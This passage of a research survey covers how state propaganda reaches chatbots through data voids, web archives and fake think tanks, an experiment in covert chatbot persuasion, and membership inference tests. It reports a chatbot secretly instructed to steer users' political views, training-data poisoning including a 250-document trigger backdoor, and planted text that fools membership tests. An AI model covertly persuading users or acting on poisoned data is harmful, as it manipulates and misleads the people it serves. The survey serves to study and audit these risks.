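*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a 2025 study in a Harvard journal on misinformation, disputes both the figure and the explanation. In April 2025 its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned falsehoods that reputable outlets had widely debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories. The researchers asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, producing 416 answers. Only 21 (5%)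 supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, linked to Pravda sites, and only four of those used the link to support the claim.

Almost all the links came from the narrow questions, 14 from NewsGuard's and 20 from the researchers' own obscure ones. The researchers therefore attribute the links to data voids, which are topics with few reliable sources. Voids form easily around invented events. Newspapers have no reason to report that Russia did not capture a particular village this week, so a search for the village may find only sites claiming that it did.

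This explains the links well but doesn't rule out manipulation. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids, perhaps on purpose, and the researchers acknowledge that people can create voids artificially. Links also show only what a chatbot retrieved. A model trained on Pravda's text could repeat it without linking to anything.

The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. The last criticism is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's breakdown, which separately lists answers that identified the disinformation. The first two are more serious, because rates based on 15 or 13 hand-picked falsehoods are weak evidence of how chatbots answer the questions people usually ask.

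### Pravda in the web archives

For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl for articles from the Pravda network. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a complete list of its pages, which makes it easy to copy. Those 40,000 articles are a tiny share of the roughly 2 billion items in a single monthly crawl, but they could be most of what exists on a subject that hardly anyone else covers.

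DFRLab could not test whether models had learned this text, because most of it appeared after the training data ended for Llama 3.1 405B, the large open model DFRLab used. Older propaganda gave mixed results. Given the opening of a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

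The pro-Chinese network Glassbridge failed because its pages load their text with a script, as most web advertisements do, so Common Crawl saved the pages without that text. The network also hosts press releases as plain text, and the model could reproduce one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN nearly verbatim.

DFRLab expects the archived Pravda pages to "almost certainly skew" future models, but its evidence shows only that a model can memorise propaganda, not that it adopts the view expressed. DFRLab also relies on the finding that 250 planted documents can compromise a model, but those documents taught the model to produce gibberish in response to a trigger, not to express political views.

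Pravda can also reach a model through more respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Almost half were on Russian-language pages and 30% on Ukrainian ones. If a Wikipedia editor restates a claim from Pravda, a developer who blocks Pravda's own addresses will still collect the claim from Wikipedia.

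### Three audits from late 2026

Later audits covered more than Pravda. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five Western European languages. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources that ISD attributes to the Russian state, and questions slanted in Russia's favour were more likely to produce such citations.

The three most recent audits were published between October and December 2026. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), written for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, examines chatbots' answers about the parliamentary election in Latvia, which has many Russian-speaking voters. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which tracks disinformation online, deliberately starts from topics that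 only Kremlin-aligned sites cover. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) summarises a study in which a program generated questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

| Audit | Questions | Languages | Models | What the audit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvia's 2026 election; 18,263 answers | Russian, English and Latvian | Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search, Google AI Overviews | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |
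| GDI | Contested or false claims in data voids; 128 answers per model | No breakdown by language | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | Answers repeating the claim, with or without a caveat | 70% for Claude and 71% for Mistral; of these, 28% and 48% presented it as true |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news about Ukraine; nearly 90,000 answers | No breakdown by language | Five leading models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Answers aligned with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

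All three audits can be right, even though their results in the last column appear to conflict, because they count different things and use different sets of questions.

### Citing, repeating and agreeing

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues counted citations regardless of the answer's content. If a chatbot correctly explains in Russian how Latvians elect their parliament and links to a Russian state news agency, that answer still counts toward the 34.6%. The researchers describe the answers as generally factual. Their main concern is that the chatbots rarely told readers when a source was state-backed.

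GDI counted repetition, which is closer to agreement but not the same thing. It asked whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that GDI says Russia has not captured. In one of its answers, Mistral said yes. Claude answered that Russia's defence ministry said so, then added that every report it found came from Russian state media and that it could find no independent confirmation. Claude's answer counts as repeating the claim, although a careful journalist might have written much the same.

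The more worrying number is the share of all answers that presented a contested or false claim as true, which is about 20% for Claude (28% of the 70% that repeated such a claim) and about 34% for Mistral (48% of 71%). Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and Mistral in 20%.

Mistral was also inconsistent. GDI asked it about Volnoye eight times and got a different answer each time, ranging from a statement that there was no evidence of a capture to a flat assertion that Russia controlled the village. Asking each question only once can therefore give a misleading picture of how a chatbot handles any single claim, even if the average over many claims is sound.

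The choice of questions matters even more than the definition. The rate for a mixed set of questions is a weighted average:

overall rate = share in data voids × rate in voids + share elsewhere × rate elsewhere

GDI's 70% and a rate well under 10% could describe the same chatbot. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of questions fall in data voids, where the chatbot repeats the false claim 70% of the time, and that it repeats the false claim for 2% of other questions. Its overall rate would be 0.03 × 0.70 + 0.97 × 0.02, or about 4%.

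Greene and Shapiro's figure is the best guide to how chatbots answer a typical question about Ukraine, because they asked by far the most questions and chose them least selectively. The rate was even lower for questions that did not start from propaganda. Their paper, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, also found that when models gave the Kremlin's perspective, they questioned it more than half the time, and that they cited reliable news sources far more often than the propaganda outlet Pravda.

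No company did best on every measure, so a ranking by one could mislead someone who cares about another. Gemini cited no Kremlin-linked sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's account, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes an Estonian Language Institute benchmark that ranks dozens of models by a different measure, whether they avoid taking positions on topics that Russia uses in its strategic narratives.

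### Why Russian-language answers cite state media

A low average can hide a much higher rate in one language. In the Latvian audit, chatbots were more than eight times as likely to cite a hostile-state source when asked a question in Russian as when asked in Latvian. Greene and Shapiro report a similar problem from another audit, about how to vote in the 2026 US election, where every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English.

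Little of the Russian gap comes from covert operations. Pravda accounted for only 1% of the hostile-state citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The rate also did not rise before the election, as it might have if someone had been flooding the web to influence the vote. In a comparison with Sweden's 2026 election, 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited such sources. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the gap comes mainly from how the assistants choose sources, and that Latvia's Russian-language media widen it.

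A simpler explanation for this gap than data voids is that a search in Russian finds what is published in Russian, and the Russian state publishes a great deal. Data voids don't explain the gap well, because the state sources appeared most often on topics with plenty of coverage. Differences in access may add to the effect. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) points out that leading newspapers in democratic countries usually charge readers or block AI crawlers, whereas state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free to copy. Training data produce a comparable gap between languages, as Waight and colleagues found for Chinese.

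The count also depends on which sources qualify as hostile, and a NATO-accredited centre is not a neutral judge of that. A Russian government website is the proper source for some questions, such as what the Kremlin said about the election. Yet citing it there raises the citation rate as much as relying on RT for an account of a massacre.

### Exclusion lists and labels

An operator can keep a list of known propaganda sites and remove them from search results before the model reads the results. GDI tested this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it.

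The list had no clear effect on what Claude concluded. Claude agreed with the claim in 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, which is too few answers to show whether the list raised or lowered agreement. A list might change the sources without changing the answers because sites that aren't on it may carry the same claim, which is likely when a network exists to copy text from site to site. Removing a bad source from a data void also doesn't add a good one, so the model has to answer from whatever is left.

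A blocklist works best against sources that don't conceal their origin. Most of the hostile-state citations in the Latvian audit went to openly Russian outlets and institutions, whose addresses rarely change, so a fairly short list could remove many of them. Covert networks can evade a blocklist by registering new addresses. DFRLab also points out that blocking a site from a chatbot's searches doesn't remove text the model has already learned.

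Auditors also have trouble checking whether a list works. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. Counting links would have missed some of the sources that influenced Claude's answers, so the researchers had to identify them by reading the answers.

GDI does not object to a chatbot reading or citing a state outlet if it names the source and gives context. Labels would do both without withholding anything from the reader, but chatbots do not add them reliably. In the 2025 study of Pravda links, 30 answers cited the network without using it to support a false claim. Only one of these explicitly identified the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented it as one side in a set of conflicting reports.

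Euronews (2026) describes a similar problem with r-FBI, an outlet under EU sanctions. In a study of answers that drew on it, 52% rejected or debunked false claims in some way, but 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning the source's status. GPT-4.1 Mini cited the outlet to support a story about processed human meat going to Ukrainian front-line warehouses. The models named in the report are small or old, and newer ones may do better.

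### Other governments that write for chatbots

Russia is not the only country doing this. In August 2026 a website called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy began publishing reports that looked like the work of an American think tank. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* attributes the site to Israel and shows that the reports had no named authors and that the institute was not a real research organisation. Wullman (2026), in *124 reports in nine days*, counts 124 reports on Gaza, genocide and antisemitism and says the site's technology was built to get content cited by ChatGPT and other AI tools.

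The Israeli government paid for the site. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, an advertising firm, Piro, created it and received nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. 404 Media found an invoice showing that the media company Havas paid Piro $100,000 for two months of work. US law requires agents of foreign governments to disclose such work, so reports of it are also in the Justice Department's public files.

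One of these is the Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026), whose title is a question someone might type into a chatbot. It begins by stating that no court has issued a verdict, which is a selective truth of the kind that fact-checking misses.

Antipov (2026), in *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира*, a report for the Russian trade site SecurityLab, adds that the institute later acknowledged its funding but maintained that the sponsor does not choose topics, review drafts or approve conclusions. When a tester used ChatGPT with web search, the chatbot found several of the reports but warned that the site's origins and funding were in dispute. Presumably it could do so because journalists had by then written about the site, and it would not have given the warning for a less well-known one.

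Antipov also describes a network of ten websites about Israel from Clock Tower X, a company run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale. One of the tasks in the company's contract is to create content that can influence how GPT phrases its answers. Common Crawl saved pages from the network 912 times between January and June 2026, and Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini cited the sites in some tests. Nobody has shown that the Hanover reports reached the training data of any particular chatbot.

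In a Hebrew report for the news site ynet, Wullman writes that Israeli officials concede the state has spent millions with unimpressive results so far. Commercial firms sell the same service to brands as generative engine optimisation. Governments have long paid for favourable articles, but a chatbot's summary of one may leave out the disclosure at the foot of the page.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

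None of these audits measures whether slanted answers change anyone's mind. Most experiments on that question recruit people to discuss a political subject with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Like FlippedRAG's user test, these experiments measure the effect of a persuasive conversation, but not how often one would happen in ordinary use.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both. They built a chatbot with the usual features, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, once participants were used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

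The subject was universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each user's existing view of the policy, at most once per session, when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks. One of those other groups then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

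Velez and colleagues measured the change in opinion in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. They also calculated how many more people would side with the chatbot in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
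| Change in hypothetical votes (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Margin of uncertainty for the votes | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect on attitudes was barely statistically significant, and the true change in votes, estimated at 1 point, could easily be zero. The open conversation's effect on attitudes was about ten times as large.

Covert persuasion failed partly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations. Immigration and abortion would have given the chatbot far fewer opportunities, since they accounted for 0.3% and 0.04% of conversations.

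Rarity is not the whole explanation, though. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached can be estimated by division:

effect on people reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats suggested more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those whose chats suggested the fewest, but their views moved no further. The messages may have been too short, since the sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one.

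The comparison is somewhat unfair to covert persuasion because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas many people in the covert group had seen their last message days or weeks before. In a side experiment, users paid to discuss social media with a favourable chatbot shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect had shrunk to 0.10 three weeks later. Some of the 21 points would probably fade as well.

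Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it about as much as other participants during the study. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make its chatbot bring up politics more often or argue harder, and more users would notice, as they did with Grok's remarks about South Africa.

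Other features of the experiment make its small effect hard to generalise. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, so a campaign on a familiar, polarised issue would probably achieve less. But the researchers used only a restrained instruction in the system prompt. They did not train a model to be more persuasive or feed it biased sources, and they think biased sources could have larger effects.

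Biased sources also work differently from a chatbot that brings up a subject when it gets the chance. Someone who asks about Volnoye has already raised the subject, and the whole answer may depend on what the search finds. Such questions are a small part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite figures from September 2026 in which about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections and voting, and about 6% were about politics and social issues in general. They expect the people who ask to be unusually interested in politics, and therefore harder to persuade.

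## Membership inference: testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is a formal test of whether a text was in a model's training data. When that data is secret, researchers have to look for traces of the text in the model's behaviour, because the sources a chatbot cites don't show what its developer trained it on. Waight and colleagues did this informally with phrases from Chinese state media. Researchers first proposed membership inference tests for genetic data, where revealing that someone's record is in a study can harm that person.

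The tester chooses between two hypotheses, that the text was in the training data (a member) or that it was not (a non-member). The tester calculates a score from the model's behaviour and calls the text a member if the score passes a chosen threshold.

### From loss to likelihood ratios

Training adjusts a model so that it gives a higher probability to each next word in its training texts. This helps with similar texts too, but usually a little less. A member should therefore be slightly easier for the model to predict than an equally difficult non-member. The standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text is its loss:

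loss = −average of log P(next token, given the text before it)

If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is 0.69, and if it gives a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. The simplest membership test averages the loss over all tokens in the text and classifies the text as a member of the training data if the average is below a threshold.

This test can give wrong results because some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. A routine press release full of stock phrases may have a lower loss than an unusual poem from the training data. One common correction divides the loss by the text's size after compression with a standard program, zlib, because repetitive text compresses well. Another, called Min-K%, uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. A third compares the loss with that of another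 model, the reference model, for which the same texts should also be easy to predict.

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, extends this comparison to many reference models. The tester trains some of them on data that includes the text and others on data that leaves it out, then records the loss of each model on the text. This gives two ranges of scores, one for each hypothesis. The tester fits a bell curve to each range and calculates how well the target model's score fits them:

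Λ = p(score | in) / p(score | out)

Suppose an article has an average loss of 2.90 in the models trained with it and 3.00 in the models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.85, Λ is about 2.7, meaning this loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the article was in the training data. This is weak evidence of membership because the losses of the two groups overlap heavily.

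Researchers usually summarise a test with its AUC, the chance that it scores a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. But AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of the non-members. Anyone who wants to accuse a developer needs a strict threshold, so researchers also fix the false-positive rate, often at 1%, and report the share of members the test catches. A test can have a respectable AUC and still catch very few members at that threshold.

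### Four thousand models

LiRA takes a lot of computation because it requires training many language models to test one. Weaker tests had done badly on language models, and nobody knew whether the tests or the models were the reason. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used LiRA in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text and ran LiRA with 128 reference models.

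Under usual training conditions, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter and a single pass through the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It peaked at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and was only 0.553 for the largest model. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 barely helped. An outsider can't train even one close copy of a commercial model, so Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what tests that use less compute could achieve in this setting.

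Repetition made members much easier to identify. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the training data. When the researchers instead trained the model for two passes on half of that data, keeping the total amount of text the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. For a larger model, it reached 0.797 after ten passes. Longer texts and texts from late in training were also easier to identify, but retraining the model with the data in a different order could often change the verdict on an individual text.

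The experiment also tested whether models could reproduce the texts that LiRA identified. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were members, while guessing would have found about 500. Yet the model was extremely unlikely to reproduce any of them. Even for the member that was easiest to extract, someone who supplied its opening would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the continuation. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a text could be identified as a member and how easily it could be extracted. A chatbot's failure to complete an article is therefore very weak evidence that the article wasn't in its training data.

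### How dates inflated earlier scores

Earlier studies often reported an AUC of around 0.8. Many used benchmarks such as WikiMIA, in which the members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members are articles from after 2023. An older model can't have trained on the non-members, but the two groups also describe different events in different words. A model from 2022 will predict an article about the 2024 Olympics badly because the events are unfamiliar. A test can get a high score by detecting that unfamiliarity, and would do just as well even if the model had trained on none of the older articles.

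Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* that Das, Zhang and Tramèr tested classifiers that used only the texts, without access to the model. These classifiers outperformed the best membership tests on several published benchmarks. In *Nob-MIAs*, Eichler, Champeil and colleagues (2024) found that correcting for dates and shared phrases was not enough to make a benchmark fair. When they chose books that text-only classifiers could not separate, most membership tests did little better than guessing.

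In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched the two groups much more carefully than earlier work had. They took members from the public training data of OLMo 2 and chose non-members of similar quality, date and vocabulary. A classifier that only counted words could not tell the groups apart. They tried 18 membership tests on models of up to 32 billion parameters. The best average AUC was 0.68, reached by two tests, one of which was the old zlib correction.

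When Shi and colleagues removed the matching, AUCs changed by up to 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the simple loss test's AUC rose by 0.29 while the zlib test's fell by 0.31. A badly matched benchmark can therefore make a test look either better or worse than it is. AUCs also depended on the type of text. The more effective tests averaged 0.86 on purpose-built collections of maths problems and 0.59 on everything else. Propaganda articles probably resemble the second group more closely.

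### A coin flip for every document

Banaei and colleagues almost entirely removed the matching problem by assigning membership at random. They repeated the last stage of pretraining, which covers 50 billion tokens, for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They added one document from each of 7,814 pairs to the training data, choosing by coin flip between two documents similar in source, length and difficulty. They used the original OLMo 2 as the reference model because it had trained on the same data in the same order, without the added documents.

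After a single exposure, the new model's predictions improved more for the inserted document than for its partner in 85.4% of 4,832 pairs of previously unused documents. But documents varied so much that the test rarely identified any individual inserted document. Its AUC was 0.767, and at a 1% false-positive rate it detected 3.8% of members. A version that accounted for how much the loss varied within each document detected 8.8%. Without a reference model, no test had an AUC above 0.57.

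The test detected scientific papers much more often when the researchers had inserted them several times. At the same false-positive rate, it caught 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. The figures for repeated papers are rough because each is based on only about 100 pairs. They suggest that an article copied across a network of sites would be much easier to detect than one that appeared once, unless the developer had removed the duplicates.

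### Newer signals and closed models

Papers on several newer tests report far better results, but many of these tests still have the old problem. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) examines attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token draws on the others. It reports an AUC of up to 0.996, with 87.9% of members caught at a 1% false-positive rate, for Llama-2-13B on a version of WikiMIA. Differences in date between members and non-members may account for much of that result.

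*G-Drift MIA* by Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) describes a test that adjusts the model slightly to make it worse at predicting a text, then measures how much its internal activity changes. The researchers fine-tuned their models to memorise the members. Their non-members were questions about later events or questions paired with wrong answers. A test could therefore separate the two groups by detecting unfamiliar or false statements rather than membership.

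Both methods need the model's internals, and most others need the probability of each token, but many commercial chatbots return only text. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only text. The researchers gave models the opening of a document, collected many continuations and measured how much they overlapped with the real ending. On WikiMIA, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was at most about 0.64. GPT-4o was harder to test than older models. The researchers acknowledge WikiMIA's date problem, and also built a harder benchmark from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles.

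Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, estimate word probabilities from a chatbot's text output. They report identifying 42% of member texts (those in the training data), on average across GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, at a 5% false-positive rate. The developers have not published these models' training data, so outsiders can't confirm which texts were members. The reliability of a result on a closed model therefore depends on the assumption used to sort texts into members and non-members.

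### Fine-tuned models

Membership tests work considerably better on fine-tuning data, because the model trains on it last and often several times. If the original model is public, it is also a nearly ideal reference, since the two models differ only in the fine-tuning.

*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from those behind IdeoINST and FlippedRAG, compares the two models token by token. It finds that fine-tuning greatly improves predictions of a subject's technical terms, in members and non-members alike. When results are averaged over a text, these large improvements hide the weaker signs of membership. The paper's test instead moves a short window along the text and counts how often each model predicts the passage in the window better. Across 11 datasets, its average AUC was 0.839, compared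 with 0.754 for the best earlier test. At a 1% false-positive rate, it identified 14.6% of members, up from 5.2%.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) examines tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong and checks whether the model still gave the correct token an unusually high probability. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, this test identified 66.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier test, and had an AUC of 0.98. GPT-2 is a 2019 model that is very small by current standards, so this result may not carry over to newer models.

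The examples in a small partisan fine-tuning dataset would probably leave clearer traces than the same number of web pages scattered through pretraining. An investigator would still need copies of the suspected examples to test for them.

### What a positive result is worth

As with filters for poisoned data, even a low false-positive rate can mislead when few of the tested texts are members. Suppose an investigator tests 10,000 texts, of which 1% are members, with a test that catches 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. It flags 10 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members. A flagged text is therefore a member only 10 times out of 109, or about 9% of the time. In general:

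share of flagged texts that are members = (m × t) / (m × t + (1 − m) × f)

Here, m is the share of members among the tested texts, t is the share of members that the test catches, and f is the false-positive rate. The table applies this formula to results at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Test | Members caught | Flagged texts that are members, if 1% of all texts are | If 50% of all texts are |
|---|---|---|---|
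| Pretraining, one exposure (Banaei and colleagues) | 3.8% | 4% | 79% |
| The example above | 10% | 9% | 91% |
| Fine-tuned models, 11 datasets (Chen and colleagues) | 14.6% | 13% | 94% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 (Ilić and colleagues) | 66.3% | 40% | 99% |

Most experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the last column. An investigator with a folder of articles usually doesn't know what share of them are members, which is part of what the test is meant to find out. Banaei and colleagues also tried to identify individual members while keeping the expected share of false accusations to 5%. With the basic comparison, they could not identify any, even when half the documents were members.

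### Proving that a model trained on a partisan source

A political investigator usually needs to know whether the developer trained the model on a particular site, rather than on a single article. This is also easier to determine, because weak signals from many articles add up. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With a weaker reference (the public version of the model from before the final training stage), the test needed 87 pairs.

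Those figures depend on comparable texts that were definitely not in the training data, which are hard to find for a real news site. Articles published after the model's release reintroduce the date problem. Articles from another site may differ in style and subject. Articles missing from Common Crawl might still be in the developer's own crawl.

Poorly chosen comparison texts can seriously mislead a membership test, because training on some texts also makes similar texts easier to predict. In the same experiment, inserting some scientific papers into the training data made other papers, which were never inserted, more predictable. This indirect effect (0.042 on the loss scale) was larger than the effect of inserting a paper itself (0.023). When the researchers compared 13 papers that were not in the training data with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the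 papers as members more than 99.9% of the time, and adding more papers would not have corrected the error.

A model trained on Russian state media could produce the same false alarm for Pravda, which copies stories from such media, even if the developer had blocked every Pravda address. A correct positive result would show only that the model had trained on the text, not that it had adopted the views in it.

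Verbatim reproduction is stronger evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage by chance. DFRLab's result for the RT article about Ukrainian laboratories is an example. According to Hallinan and colleagues, Jie Zhang and others argue that verbatim reproduction could prove the use of a text with a controlled rate of false positives. But most training texts can't be recovered this way, and even an exact reproduction doesn't show which copy the developer collected.

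Publishers can make later tests more reliable by writing two versions of a sentence, publishing one chosen at random and keeping the other private as a fair comparison. Banaei and colleagues list related methods, including copyright traps and watermarks. These methods help a newspaper protect its own articles, but an investigator can't add them to articles that a propaganda site has already published.

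For current commercial chatbots, a membership test can support other evidence that a partisan source was in the training data, but it can rarely prove it. A negative result is even weaker evidence that the source was absent, because in Banaei and colleagues' experiment the tests without a reference model did little better than guessing on documents known to be in the training data.

### Poisoned evidence

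All these tests assume that nobody has tampered with the training data. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) showed that someone who can plant text in that data can make a membership test give the wrong answer. The planted text doesn't need to change what the chatbot tells its users.

Membership inference is difficult partly because it's unclear what counts as a member. If a developer removes an article but keeps a page that quotes half of it, people could reasonably disagree about whether the article was in the data. Researchers have proposed counting a text as a member if the data contained something sufficiently similar, such as a text that shares a run of seven tokens with it. Such definitions don't exactly match how the model responds, because a planted text can make the target easy to predict without meeting the definition, or meet it and have almost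 no effect.

Mangaokar and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6.9 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary and planted text. Under the seven-token definition, on one of their two datasets, the AUC fell from 0.59 to 0.25 for the simple loss test and from 0.65 to 0.09 for a test with a reference model. An AUC this far below 0.5 means that the test usually ranks non-members above members.

Testing a whole collection did not help. Before the poisoning, a dataset-level test correctly found strong evidence that the members were in the training data (a p-value of 0.007) and no such evidence for the non-members (0.952). Afterwards, the p-value was 0.999 for the members and below 0.001 for the non-members, so the test gave the wrong result for both.

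The team also proved that the better a test separates members from non-members on clean data, the more errors it makes on poisoned data, provided the attacker can find planted texts that closely imitate the effect of members and non-members. This fits the experiment, where the test with a reference model was the most accurate before poisoning and the least accurate afterwards.

Mangaokar and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, with one family of models and a few hundred target texts, and did not test pretraining, where planted text would be far more diluted. Their result is still a reason for caution in political disputes, because both sides might have a motive to tamper with the evidence. A campaign could try to make it look as if a developer had trained on extremist material, and a propagandist could try to hide material that the developer had used. An auditor with access to the training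 data could settle such a dispute by searching for the text directly.

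## What membership and property inference reveal about people, and how to limit it

Investigators use membership tests to learn what a developer trained a model on, but the same tests can expose the people who wrote the training text. Suppose a political party fine-tunes a chatbot only on messages from its supporters, and one message asks when the local office opens. The message isn't political, but anyone who can show that it was in the training data learns which party its writer supports.

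The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation puts information that reveals political opinions in a special category, as it does information about health and religion. Organisations may not process it unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A harmless text can therefore become sensitive because of the dataset it belongs to.

The risk comes mainly from people who might have a copy of the message to test, such as an employer, a relative or the operator of a messaging service. If the message openly praises the party, they learn little more from the test.

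Few datasets come entirely from one side. Suppose 90% of the people in the dataset support the party, compared with 40% of everyone else, and a positive test result has an even chance of being right. The chance that the writer supports the party is then:

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65

Even this unreliable test raised the estimate from about 40% to 65%. The 90% figure describes the whole dataset. A model can leak that too, and estimating it from the model's behaviour is called property inference.

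Attribute inference means guessing a person's traits, such as age or political party, from their own writing. A capable model can do this with text it has never processed before, so no training data has to leak.

### Records that the developer rejected

Developers often collect more text than they use. *CoLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether outsiders can tell which records a developer considered, including those it discarded. Someone who applied to join a clinical trial or wrote to a political party may want to keep that private, whether or not the developer trained on their record.

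In experiments with an image classifier, the researchers assumed that the tester knew how the developer had selected the data. Their test distinguished the original pool from outside images with an average AUC of 0.61 when the developer kept 20% of the pool and 0.97 when it kept 60%. Ordinary membership tests averaged 0.62 at best.

For Pythia-160M, a small language model, the AUC was above 0.80 even when the tester didn't know the selection method. This is weaker evidence of a leak than it seems, because the score was based on how similar the texts were to one another, not on the model's answers. It may have detected only differences between the two sets of texts, just as many earlier membership tests detected differences in their dates. The worry about rejected records is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show that a language model reveals them.

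### The make-up of a whole dataset

The main evidence on property inference comes from medical data. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-1, Pythia and Llama-3 on ChatDoctor, a collection of conversations between patients and doctors. They used versions of the dataset in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women, then tried to recover that share from the fine-tuned models. With a larger version of the dataset, they tried to recover the shares of conversations about mental disorders, digestive disorders and childbirth.

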